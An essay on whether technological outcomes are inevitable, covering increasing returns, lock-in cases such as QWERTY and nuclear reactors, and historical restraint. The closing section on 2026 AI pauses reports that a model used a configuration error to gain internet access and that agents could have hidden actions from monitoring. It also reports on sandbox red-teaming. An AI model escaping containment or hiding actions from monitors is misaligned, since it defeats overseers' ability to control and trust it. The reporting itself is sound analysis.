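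| Type S | 6 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of B |

At first everyone buys their favourite, so A's lead rises by one with each R and falls by one with each S, like a gambler's winnings on repeated coin tosses. If B gets 41 adopters ahead, its extra value of 4.1 outweighs an R's preference of 4, so the Rs switch and everyone buys B from then on. If A gets 41 ahead, the Ss switch and everyone buys A.

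A lead that moves by coin tosses will eventually reach 41 in one direction or the other, so lock-in is certain. In this example it takes about 1,700 adopters on average, and each technology is equally likely to win. If the Ss were less attached to B and switched when A was only 21 ahead, A's chance would be 41/(41 + 21), or 66 per cent. An observer who knew everyone's preferences could calculate these odds but could not predict which technology would win.

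In Arthur's account, the outcome is caused but not inevitable. His "small events" are events the observer doesn't know about, such as the day each machine wears out, and he accepted that someone with complete knowledge could predict the result.

A worse technology can also win without any luck. Suppose that all buyers are alike, that technology A is worth 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A, and that technology B is worth 8 plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter of B. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and every later buyer chooses it too. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20, whereas B would have been worth 38. Any observer could have predicted this, but no single buyer had a reason to go first with B. A government could have reversed the outcome by buying the first seven units of B, but by the hundredth adoption of A a small subsidy would no longer change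 buyers' choices.

These results depend on returns that keep increasing. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as engineers use up the best sites for dams, so it tends to share the market with other sources in fairly predictable proportions. Two technologies can also coexist if the gains from experience run out, or if they suit different users. Cotton manufacturers used two kinds of spinning machine side by side until the 1920s, because one was more efficient and the other could handle a wider range of cotton. Premise 5 is therefore much more likely to hold in some industries than in others.

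### Songs in parallel worlds

Economists can't rerun the market for cars, but the sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran several copies of a small music market at the same time. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), they recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by bands they didn't know. Participants could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars, and download it.

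Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers used this group's downloads as their measure of a song's quality. The others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most popular at the top, which made the choices of others harder to ignore.

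Popularity was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, which saw no download counts. Which songs did well also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. Watts later gave the example in the *New York Times* of a song that ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another.

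Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could finish almost anywhere in the rankings. Watts reported that a song among the five best had about a 50 per cent chance of finishing in the top five, compared with roughly 10 per cent if success had been pure luck.

In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the researchers reversed the popularity ranking so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run.

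The experiments show convincingly that copying can make outcomes diverge even when the products, the starting conditions and the kind of people are the same. They are weaker evidence about machines, because a mill owner can measure how much coal an engine burns, while nobody can measure how good a song is except by asking listeners. However, each participant took part only once and could not discuss the songs with others, and the researchers suspected that social influence is much stronger in real markets.

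### Keyboards, engines and reactors

The best-known real case is the QWERTY keyboard. Arthur recounts that Christopher Sholes, an American inventor, found in 1873 that the type bars on his machine jammed when the keys were in alphabetical order, and rearranged the keys until the bars jammed less. Remington, a gun and sewing-machine maker, produced about 1,000 of the machines. Employers bought them, so typists learned the layout. That led teachers to teach it, which in turn led other manufacturers to adopt it.

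The economic historian Paul David made the case of the QWERTY keyboard famous in 1985. He argued that the keyboard and the typist's training are parts of one system, that the system becomes cheaper to use as it spreads, and that the training is costly to undo. These conditions kept QWERTY in place after jamming was no longer a problem, even though August Dvorak had patented a supposedly much faster layout in the 1930s. Arthur repeated a claim that it was 35 per cent faster.

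The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). Much of the evidence for Dvorak's layout came from a US Navy study during the Second World War, which they found badly designed, and Dvorak himself had served in the Navy as an efficiency expert. In a government test in 1956, typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed about a month of daily practice to regain their old speed. After that, they improved more slowly than a group who practised on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that QWERTY had to compete with many rival machines for buyers.

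Their criticism undermines the claim that the world is stuck with a bad keyboard, but it does much less to show that QWERTY had to win. If several layouts are about equally good, competition does little to favour any one of them, and an early lead can decide which wins with little loss in quality. Arthur's clearest example involves no loss. Some early clocks, including one in Florence cathedral, had hands that turned anticlockwise, but clockmakers stopped building them after about 1550. Railway gauges are a similar case. *Path Dependence*, an entry in an encyclopedia of economic history, explains that a railway benefits from using the same gauge as its neighbours.

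Premise 5 fails in such cases, though the failure often matters little. Determinists can concede that accident set the direction of clock hands. A better test would be a case where the losing technology was clearly superior, but such cases are harder to establish than the literature sometimes suggests. IIASA and *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical guide, both state as fact that VHS beat Betamax, a better video format. But early VHS tapes could record for two hours and Betamax tapes for only one, which mattered to anyone who wanted to record a film.

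Arthur's own candidate was the steam car. He thought petrol gained its decisive lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models happened to be better than the steam cars of the day and large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol. He cited an estimate from a 1970 NASA study that a modern steam car engine could weigh about the same as a petrol engine and cost no more in fuel. But nobody had mass-produced such a car, and Arthur himself advised caution about engineering claims.

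Nuclear power is the most important of the disputed cases. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argued that light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core, came to dominate the world market although experts considered other designs better. The US Navy had chosen light water for submarines and spent heavily on developing it. By the time electricity companies wanted reactors, manufacturers had years of experience with that design. In his doctoral thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, Cowan had found in simulations that stronger learning effects bring earlier lock-in and make the inferior technology more likely to win. If each use improves a technology a lot, people stop trying the alternatives before they know much about them.

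The Navy's choice of light water was hardly an accident, since it was a sensible way to get the compact reactor a submarine needs. Military competition selected the design for submarines, and the power industry then adopted it for generating electricity. Premise 5 fails here for a different reason than in Arthur's coin tosses, and perhaps a more common one, because the advantages that matter early in a technology's life are often not those that matter later. The case also depends on the judgement that the alternatives were better. Britain built a series of gas-cooled reactors that ran badly over budget, while Canada's heavy-water design worked well enough to sell abroad.

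Dafoe thinks many claims of path dependence are probably overstated. He told 80,000 Hours that even heavy early investment in another technology would often have made little difference, because costs and benefits favoured the one that won. In the same conversation, Wiblin suggested that the electric cars of the early twentieth century could not have succeeded then, but that with more foresight electric cars might have arrived five or ten years earlier than they did. Their later history supports Dafoe to some extent, since they returned once batteries were good enough, despite a century of investment in petrol engines, filling stations and mechanics.

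Nobody can observe how good the losing technology would have become. Petrol engines have had more than a century of development by an enormous industry and steam engines for cars have not, so comparing them today is weak evidence of which would be better if each had received the same effort. Dafoe's view is most convincing where physics sets a large gap that development could not close, as it did for electric cars with lead batteries, and least convincing where the winner's advantage consists mainly of improvements made after it won.

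### Momentum

Arthur's adopters are stuck because the rival technology is worth less to each of them. Thomas Hughes saw a broader kind of persistence in mature technologies, which he called momentum. As a technology matures, it acquires factories, trained staff, suppliers, customers, laws and university courses, and the people involved have reasons to keep it going.

One of Hughes's cases was the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, engineers at the company BASF learned to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen at very high pressure. After the war, the firm looked for other uses for its expensive plants and its specialists in high-pressure chemistry. It used them to make methanol, and then petrol from coal. By the early 1930s oil was so cheap that the coal petrol could not compete. In 1933 IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, signed an agreement under which the new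 Nazi government guaranteed a price for the coal petrol. The earlier investments had given the managers a strong motive to sign, though the technology did not force them to.

American cities are a more familiar example. Dafoe mentions that once people have built a city around the car, with homes far from shops and offices, adding a dense, walkable centre becomes very hard. Here the lock-in comes from roads and houses that last for many decades, so it would continue even if every resident came to prefer walking.

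Momentum makes short-range forecasts easier, but it weakens premise 5, because the first system to gain it may keep its place even after better ones become possible.

### Hardware and research ideas in AI

The computer scientist Sara Hooker applied a similar argument to her own field in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argued that a research idea often succeeds because it suits the hardware and software available at the time, not because it is better than the alternatives.

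Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had worked out the essential methods for training them by the 1980s. But neural networks need huge numbers of multiplications at once, and the computers of the time carried out instructions mostly one after another. Graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games, can do many multiplications at once, and researchers began to use them for neural networks in the 2000s. She describes how a Google project in 2012 used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

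Dafoe draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. He says the basic insights had little effect for decades because computing was too expensive. Once it became cheap enough for any doctoral student to experiment, somebody was bound to discover how well neural networks work. The breakthrough therefore could not have come much earlier and was unlikely to come much later.

The two accounts agree about what held neural networks back but differ over whether cheap computing of the right kind was inevitable. Dafoe treats the price of computation as a single trend, whereas Hooker stresses that the price can fall for some calculations and not others. If millions of people had not wanted to play video games, suitable chips might have arrived years later, and researchers might have spent those years improving methods that ran well on ordinary processors. That would have changed the timing and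 perhaps the form of AI. Still, someone would probably have built a chip for doing many multiplications at once eventually, since film studios, weather forecasters and weapons laboratories all had uses for one.

In 2026 Hooker's argument remains plausible but untested. Nearly all leading language models still build on the transformer, which runs very efficiently on graphics chips, and chip designers now tailor their products to it. Some developers have released models that combine it with other designs, but the alternatives that have made progress, such as Mamba (2023), were designed to run well on the same chips. We would expect this pattern if Hooker is right, but also if the transformer is simply a very good design. Nobody has given a very different idea the hardware and money needed to find out which explanation is correct.

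### One officer in 1983

Increasing returns magnify small events gradually. One reply to Barnett and colleagues is that history also has a few decisive moments, when one person's choice has enormous effects, and that a succession of such moments makes histories diverge. The standard example is Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983. When the system reported five incoming American missiles, he correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Another example is Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who is said to have prevented his submarine from firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis.

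Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack. His superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch, and Soviet radar would have detected no missiles. But even a small chance of nuclear war means that a great deal can depend on who happens to be on duty.

However many accidents history contains, they add up to a lasting difference only if something magnifies or preserves them. In the coin-toss version of the urn, chance decides the color of every ball, yet the share of red still approaches one half. A nuclear war would certainly make the effects of an accident last for the countries involved, but it is less obvious whether it would do so for the technologies that people eventually develop.

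A war in 1983 would have killed a great many people and destroyed most of the world's leading laboratories. Survivors in the southern hemisphere would still have had textbooks, machine tools and working computers. If they had rebuilt an industrial society, they would probably have developed many of the same technologies, but later and in different countries. They might not have managed it, because people had already burned much of the coal and oil that is easiest to reach. Assuming they could have rebuilt, Petrov's decision had less effect on which machines people would build than on when they would build them and who would be alive to do it.

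The philosopher William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) extends this reasoning to human extinction. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would develop a technological civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, he gives about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos. On these estimates, preventing human extinction affects who occupies the region more than whether anyone does.

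Both numbers are guesses, and Gould, who doubted that anything like humans would evolve again, would have put the first much lower. But suppose that MacAskill is right and that octopuses or aliens would one day build reactors and computers. A hard determinist about technology could then claim that Petrov changed nothing essential. That would be true of the list of inventions, but Barnett and colleagues say that the course of *civilisation* is fixed. That includes who lives in it and how, and it would be absurd to say that Petrov made no essential difference to those things.

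### Accidents that could last

MacAskill mainly addresses the objection that, extinction aside, the effects of anything people do now will disappear over time. He looks for effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilisation, and that predictably change how good the future is likely to be. He calls this persistent path-dependence.

Nearly all empires, religions and laws have changed or disappeared, but MacAskill argues that history could still settle into one lasting state, just as a roulette ball moves wildly while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot. Past rulers lost control because they died, could not choose their successors' values, and faced rebellions, foreign rivals and new inventions. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove most of these causes of change.

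His central example is a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution forever. It trains an artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, to understand and enforce the constitution. It puts all military and police robots under the AI's control and stores copies of the AI in many places. If later versions drift from their original purpose, the power reloads the first copy to check them. The argument depends heavily on whether engineers could build an AI that reliable, which is an open question.

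A ruler would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its position for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". For lock-in to be permanent, the risk of losing power must also keep shrinking quickly from one period to the next, which no government has achieved so far. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per period, the government has only a 35 per cent chance of lasting through ten periods and no chance of lasting for ever. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each time, the chance of lasting for ever is about 81 per cent.

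MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future could be, mostly in ways other than extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is his personal judgement, and he does not claim to be confident that the necessary events will occur.

His account is compatible with a good deal of determinism about machines. He describes a possible state of "technological maturity", in which a society has discovered essentially everything it could, and many different histories could lead there. They would differ in who holds power and what those people value. Competition has so far tended to undo such differences, as Perry's steamships did in Japan, but a single world government would have no outside rival to undo them. Several powers could be equally secure if defence became much easier than attack, for instance between distant star systems. Whoever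 settled each system first might then keep it indefinitely.

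## How far societies have refused or redirected technologies

Luck and lock-in can change which technology wins without anyone intending it. People can also try to change the result by banning a technology, slowing it down or paying for a rival. The selection argument implies that these efforts cannot succeed for long, because its third premise includes the claim that nobody can suspend competition. If people have suspended competition for long periods when a technology offered a large advantage, then hard determinism about technology is false.

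### What counts as a better bicycle

Competition removes less effective designs only if something determines what counts as effective. In Lenski's flasks, that was growth. With machines, the people who buy, use or oppose them help decide, and social constructivists think this leaves the outcome open. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued for this view in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), using the bicycle as their example.

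Pinch and Bijker found that several serious rival bicycle designs competed at the same time, whereas the usual history traces a straight line from the high-wheeled Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing, to the modern bicycle. Some makers modified the high-wheeler to make it safer, in models such as the Xtraordinary (1878) and the Facile (1879). Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 had a fairly low front wheel and a chain driving the back one. With hindsight it looks like the ancestor of today's bicycle, but it failed commercially.

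Pinch and Bijker argue that a design has a problem only if some group of people sees one, and different groups judged the Ordinary, a high-wheeled bicycle, differently. Its riders were mostly young men with money and nerve, who rode for sport. Most people thought women should not ride it at all, so women used tricycles. Some villagers disliked bicycles enough to throw stones at riders or push sticks into the wheels.

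Pinch and Bijker's best example is the air-filled tyre, which John Boyd Dunlop introduced in the late 1880s to reduce vibration. Sporting cyclists on high-wheelers didn't think vibration was a problem, the public laughed at the look of the tyre, and most engineers thought it was a monstrosity. Then somebody fitted it to a racing bicycle, which beat every rival, and soon no serious racer used anything else. The sportsmen had accepted the tyre as a way to go faster rather than to reduce vibration. Pinch and Bijker point out that speed on a track was not inherently the right test for a machine that most people would ride on ordinary roads.

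In their account, the invention of the safety bicycle took nineteen years, from 1879 to 1898, as people settled on low wheels, a rear chain, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres. In *The Social Construction of Technology*, Klein and Kleinman state the general claim behind such studies, which is that technical facts allow several designs, so whichever one emerges "could have been different".

The bicycle study shows a gap in premise 3, because a structure can be less effective only by some standard, and people choose the standard. The study is much weaker evidence that a different bicycle could have become dominant. On the Ordinary, each turn of the pedals turned the front wheel once, so a fast machine needed a very large wheel. Chain gearing removed that need, leaving the high wheel with little advantage to offset its danger. The design that replaced it was faster, safer and more comfortable,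 so it would have met most of the standards that any of these groups was likely to choose. It has also lasted for more than a century in countries with very different attitudes to sport and to women.

The air tyre had two inventors, which also suggests that the result did not depend on one group's taste. William Thomson, a Scot, patented one in 1845 (Slate, 2014). It failed commercially, and people had forgotten it by the time Dunlop reinvented it. Demand seems to have affected when the tyre succeeded more than whether it did.

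A later decision supports the constructivists' case more strongly. In 1933 the French cyclist Francis Faure broke the one-hour distance record on a recumbent bicycle, whose rider leans back and so meets less air resistance. The next year, the sport's governing body excluded such machines from its races and records. Racing cyclists have ridden upright ever since, and manufacturers have concentrated on upright frames. But commuters remained free to buy recumbents and few did, so the ruling probably explains only part of the upright bicycle's success.

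### Winner on talk of inevitability

Langdon Winner attacked the language of inevitability in *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998), a column for MIT Technology Review. Business writers were calling technology a "tectonic force", and news magazine writers were saying that electronic surveillance was already too entrenched to resist. Winner replied that anyone who looks closely at a technology finds engineers, corporate planners and interest groups making choices. He wrote that household refrigerators run on electric motors rather than gas because of the electric power industry's influence over consumers decades earlier.

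The gas refrigerator was a real alternative to the electric one, and an American company sold almost silent gas models into the 1950s. It is hard to know whether they would have kept up with electric models with the same investment, just as it is hard to know for the steam car.

Winner's most important point is that if everyone thinks a trend is inescapable, few people will resist it, and it will probably become inescapable. He added that people who predict such trends benefit through lecture fees and book contracts. That is a reason to be careful with claims of inevitability from people who have something to sell, though it doesn't make the claims false. Winner overstated his own case when he wrote that nothing in technological change is historically necessary, since some inventions have to come before others, as lenses had to come before telescopes.

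Langdon Winner was only partly an ally of Pinch and Bijker. In *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty* (1993), he criticised social constructivists at length, partly because they studied the groups that had a say in a design and neglected those that had none. Klein and Kleinman report a similar complaint, that the approach neglects power and social structure. This matters for hard determinism because a choice by electricity companies is not a choice by society. The refrigerator could have been different, but the people who bought one may have had almost no influence over which kind was made.

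### Five cases of restraint

A society loses little by giving up a better bicycle or refrigerator. Cases where a country could lose its wealth or independence by refusing a technology are a harder test of Premise 3.

| Technology | Advantage forgone | How soon it would have paid | Substitutes | How long restraint has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern firearms in Tokugawa Japan | Stronger defence against foreigners | Hardly at all until foreign warships came | Swords, bows and old matchlocks | More than 200 years, until the 1850s |
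| Nuclear power | Steady electricity with little imported fuel | Ten years or more to build a plant, decades to repay it | Coal, gas, hydroelectric, wind and solar power | Since 1978 in Austria; about 30 years without new orders in the United States |
| Nuclear weapons | The ability to deter almost any invasion | As soon as a state has a few working weapons | A nuclear-armed ally | About 80 years for most states |
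| Biological weapons | A cheap way to kill very large numbers | Days or weeks into a war, with unpredictable results | Nuclear, chemical and conventional weapons | Since 1975 under a treaty, with serious violations |
| Human cloning | Copies of people with rare talents | Twenty years or more, since the children have to grow up | Ordinary reproduction, fertility treatment and education | About 30 years since the first cloned sheep |

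Nuclear power is a weak example of refusal in the United States, because cost was much of the reason utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978. They did so after years of overspending, slowing demand and protests, and existing reactors still supply almost a fifth of the country's electricity. Austria is a clearer example. In 1978 its voters decided, by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent, not to switch on a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. France built dozens of reactors in the same period and gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them. Both countries are rich European democracies, and in almost fifty years competition has not eliminated either one or made it adopt the other's policy.

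Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of the premise, because the advantage they give is immediate and enormous. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states. By 1980 five states had declared arsenals, India had tested a device and Israel almost certainly had some weapons. Nine states have them today. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan worked towards a bomb and stopped, and South Africa built six and dismantled them around 1990. Kennedy meant his forecast as a warning, and it may have failed partly because of the treaties and the pressure on allies that followed, so a forecast can help to prevent what it predicts.

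Germany and Japan could have built nuclear weapons decades ago but chose not to, and they are among the richest countries in the world. However, American protection gives them some of the security that their own weapons would provide. Ukraine, which had no such protection, gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine may never have been able to use the warheads without codes from Moscow, but most governments will still have concluded that giving up nuclear weapons is dangerous without an ally's protection.

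The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and an international convention banning them came into force in 1975 with no system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Yet it never gave the Soviet Union a usable advantage in its competition with the countries that had stopped.

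Human cloning is the least tested of the five cases. Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in 1996, was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and few parents would accept those odds even if cloning were legal. Many countries have banned human cloning, but the United States has no federal ban, and no one has credibly claimed to have cloned a person. The scientist He Jiankui ignored a shared prohibition on a related technology, announcing in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos. Most scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and other scientists did not rush to copy him.

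The shoguns could limit guns in Japan because they ruled all the lords, which suspended military competition inside the country, and because the sea kept foreign rivals away. They were also protecting themselves, since a lord with modern artillery would have been a threat.

### A rule for when restraint works

Barnett and colleagues think societies can easily forgo a technology when a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price, as coal and gas do for nuclear power. They think societies have held back from cloning because it might take many decades or even centuries to give them a competitive advantage. But if a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, they expect that people may delay or regulate it but will fail to prevent its development.

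Besides nuclear weapons, they cite three attempts at control that failed. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press but did not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but its efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

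In all three cases, one or a few governments tried to stop other people from using something they badly wanted. None was an agreement among rivals to all go without it. The printing example is also doubtful. Censorship failed in much of northern Europe, but in Spain and Italy, where the Inquisition backed it, Protestants remained a tiny minority.

Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, attacked the rule in *Technocalvinism*, an essay named after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before birth who will be saved. He objects that Barnett and colleagues first claim that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are in place, but later claim this only of technologies with a decisive advantage. He also calls their position unfalsifiable, because if people could develop a technology and don't, its absence becomes evidence that it lacked a decisive advantage.

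The order in which Barnett and colleagues argue supports the first charge, that they chose their conditions to fit the exceptions. They claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies whatever it chooses, then raise nuclear power and cloning as apparent exceptions and add a condition to deal with each. A rule made this way will always fit the exceptions that produced it. But the conditions are not just an excuse, because Dafoe had published similar ones ten years earlier to describe when military and economic competition should have strong effects.

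The objection that the rule can't be falsified is fair as the rule stands, but specifying in advance how large an advantage counts, how close a substitute has to be and how many years to wait would fix this. Without a deadline, a defender of the rule can call any ban that still holds a delay. Barnett and colleagues allow centuries for cloning, so nobody alive today could see that prediction proved wrong.

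Until someone makes those repairs, the best available test is to apply the rule to cases that did not shape it. Tokugawa Japan fits, because modern guns offered it little while no rival was near, and its restraint collapsed when rivals arrived. Biological weapons fit badly, because the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention even though its vast nuclear arsenal was an excellent substitute. Having a substitute evidently does not make restraint easy when nobody can check who is cheating.

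Nuclear weapons fit the version of the rule that says someone will build a technology, but not the version the selection argument requires, in which competition removes or converts those who go without it. Somebody was probably going to build nuclear weapons, and the states that have them show no sign of giving them up, although they have cut the world's stock from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But dozens of states that could have built them have not, and over eighty years competition has mostly neither removed nor converted those states. A defender can reply that an American alliance is a substitute for a bomb. That may be true, but if "substitute" covers a diplomatic promise as well as a lump of coal, the rule rules out fewer outcomes.

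### Paying for a different winner

Drago's examples are mostly about redirecting technology. He argues that at any level of knowledge, people can decide what to develop first, such as defences against hacking before new means of attack. He says nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. This approach is usually called differential technological development.

Solar and wind power are his best evidence. Both cost far more than coal for decades. Governments subsidised them anyway because of climate change, manufacturers learned from each round of production, and prices fell until the new sources could compete. Renewables now produce about a third of all electricity, not close to half as he says, and much of that comes from hydroelectric dams that are older than the subsidies. The change is still very large, and it fits Arthur's model, in which a government can change which technology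 wins by buying the first units.

In this case, governments left competition in place but changed the costs, which gave the technology they had chosen an advantage. That makes redirection much easier than refusal, because a country that adopts cheap solar panels gives up nothing to its rivals. Redirection works only if the preferred technology can eventually compete without subsidies, and the people paying the early subsidies cannot be sure that it will.

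Drago cites the Apollo programme as a public effort that advanced technology by decades, and it did give makers of integrated circuits an early market. But travel to the Moon brought no profit and, once the Americans had won the race, little further prestige. Astronauts landed there six times between 1969 and 1972, and nobody returned to the surface for more than half a century afterwards.

His last example is AI. He argues that Google did not maximise its profits when it published the transformer design, and points out that OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return. He thinks choices like these brought AI with general abilities decades closer. If he is right, people had a great deal of control over when AI arrived. Barnett and colleagues could accept that, since they claim much less about timing than about what people eventually build.

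Drago also asks why a company that believes its goal is inevitable needs to persuade anyone to join it. But someone can work towards an inevitable result to bring it about sooner or to make money from it, and Barnett and colleagues say they want automation sooner. Both sides have a commercial interest. Mechanize ends its essay by advertising for engineers, and Drago's company builds AI for individual users, the kind of product he says people should choose.

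### When rivals can trust each other

Refusing a military technology is harder than redirecting an industry, because each side must worry about what the other will do. A small model, in which two states can each adopt a weapon or refrain, shows what the decision depends on. The table gives the value of each outcome to the first state, using invented numbers, where *a* is the value of being the only one to adopt. The second state faces the same choice.

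| First state's choice | Second state refrains | Second state adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 3 | 0 |
| Adopt | *a* | 1 |

If *a* is more than 3, each state does better by adopting, whatever the other does. Both therefore adopt and get 1, when they could have had 3 each if both had refused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Barnett and colleagues in effect assume that rivals face it with every technology that gives a quick, overwhelming advantage.

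If *a* is less than 3, the right choice depends on trust. Suppose that the first state thinks its rival will refrain with probability p. It can expect 3p from refraining and *a*p + (1 − p) from adopting, so it does better to refrain if

p > 1/(4 − *a*)

When *a* is 2, a state will refrain only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. When *a* is 2.8, it has to be at least 83 per cent sure. In this range Winner's self-fulfilling prophecy is literally correct, because the same two states will race if they expect a race and refrain if each expects the other to.

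The gain from cheating on an agreement, *a*, depends on enforcement as well as on the technology. If inspectors catch a cheat after six months, it has a much smaller lead than it would after ten undisturbed years, and the threat of sanctions reduces the gain further. Whether competition can be suspended therefore depends partly on how well people can check on each other and keep agreements, which can change.

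Jan Kulveit, who wrote with Hadshar about basins of convergence, made a similar objection to Barnett and colleagues. He concedes that humanity is not very good at acting together at present, but he thinks the trend is towards more deliberate, large-scale action. A civilisation that could act deliberately could choose its path through the tree of technologies. He expects a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build technology that takes power away from humans.

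One reply to Kulveit is that such a change would take centuries, while the most important decisions about AI may be only years away. Past international agreements partly support both sides. An international body now inspects nuclear plants around the world, which none did before the 1950s. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every country eventually joined. But cooperation can also be lost. The United States left a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and another banning medium-range missiles in 2019.

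*On the emergence of history's reins*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, develops the idea furthest. It describes a series of forces that have shaped the world without foresight, from physics to biological evolution to culture, and adds markets and arms races as forces that people create without choosing them. A "choice transition" would occur if some person, group or coalition became able to foresee new forces of this kind and decide which to allow. The essay gives three conditions: enough foresight, enough concern for the long term, and enough ability to coordinate. The world now falls far short of all three, but the writers' best guess is that somebody will very likely meet them eventually.

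Some writers think AI could help societies agree on limits to technology and check that they are kept. AI systems could negotiate for people who don't have the time, or inspect a rival's laboratory and report whether it was keeping an agreement, without revealing its secrets. If both sides trusted it, such an inspector would address the main weakness of the biological weapons treaty, which is its lack of a formal system for verifying compliance.

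AI could also make deliberate choice harder. A company can now follow its owners' values to some extent, because its competitors can expand only so far and employ people with consciences of their own. Companies run by AI systems might not be limited in either way, and competition among them could leave much less room for any aim except growth. Even this would probably only postpone the transition to deliberate choice, since the people or institutions that the systems served could eventually make agreements.

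They base "very likely" on judgement rather than calculation, and they accept that the world's complexity could grow faster than anyone's ability to steer it. The transition would not necessarily be good, since either a democratic world republic or an immortal dictator could bring it about, and they doubt that anyone could ever reverse it. Premise 3 would be false from then on, much as in MacAskill's example of a constitution that AI enforces forever.

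### Pauses and pledges in 2026

Barnett and colleagues describe conditions under which attempts to restrain a technology fail, and AI meets them better than most technologies do. They expect AI to raise productivity in almost every field and argue that a country that refused it would quickly fall behind. Whether anyone has managed to slow down is a simpler question than whether companies can avoid automating whole jobs.

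Some evidence from 2026 supports their prediction. In February the AI company Anthropic dropped its safety policy's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In the model, a company gains little by refraining when it expects its rivals to continue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September President Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, a policy rationale that matches premise 3.

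But companies did pause some of their work. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, cut off internet access, and resumed training on 1 October. Later that month METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said an earlier review had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

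We can tell a delay from a change of course by looking at what is different after the pause. Less than a month later, OpenAI was training the same kind of model as before. It now blocks internet access during training, which is useful if it lasts, but the pause did not change what the company is trying to build. The pause also seems to have been in the company's own interest, since an AI developer that cannot contain its models faces lawsuits and angry governments.

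A delay can still change a technology's course if people use the time to prepare something else first, as Drago recommends for defences against hacking. A few weeks is long enough to repair a security system but far too short to negotiate a treaty.

Two proposals from September went beyond repairs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Later that month, the White House and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so the only penalty for breaking it is damage to a company's reputation. But auditors could make later agreements easier by giving each company better reason to believe that the others were keeping their promises.

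The United States and China also agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that these would start by November. Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, though they differ over the name, since Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "AI". On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that a meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and warned against illusions about their differences.

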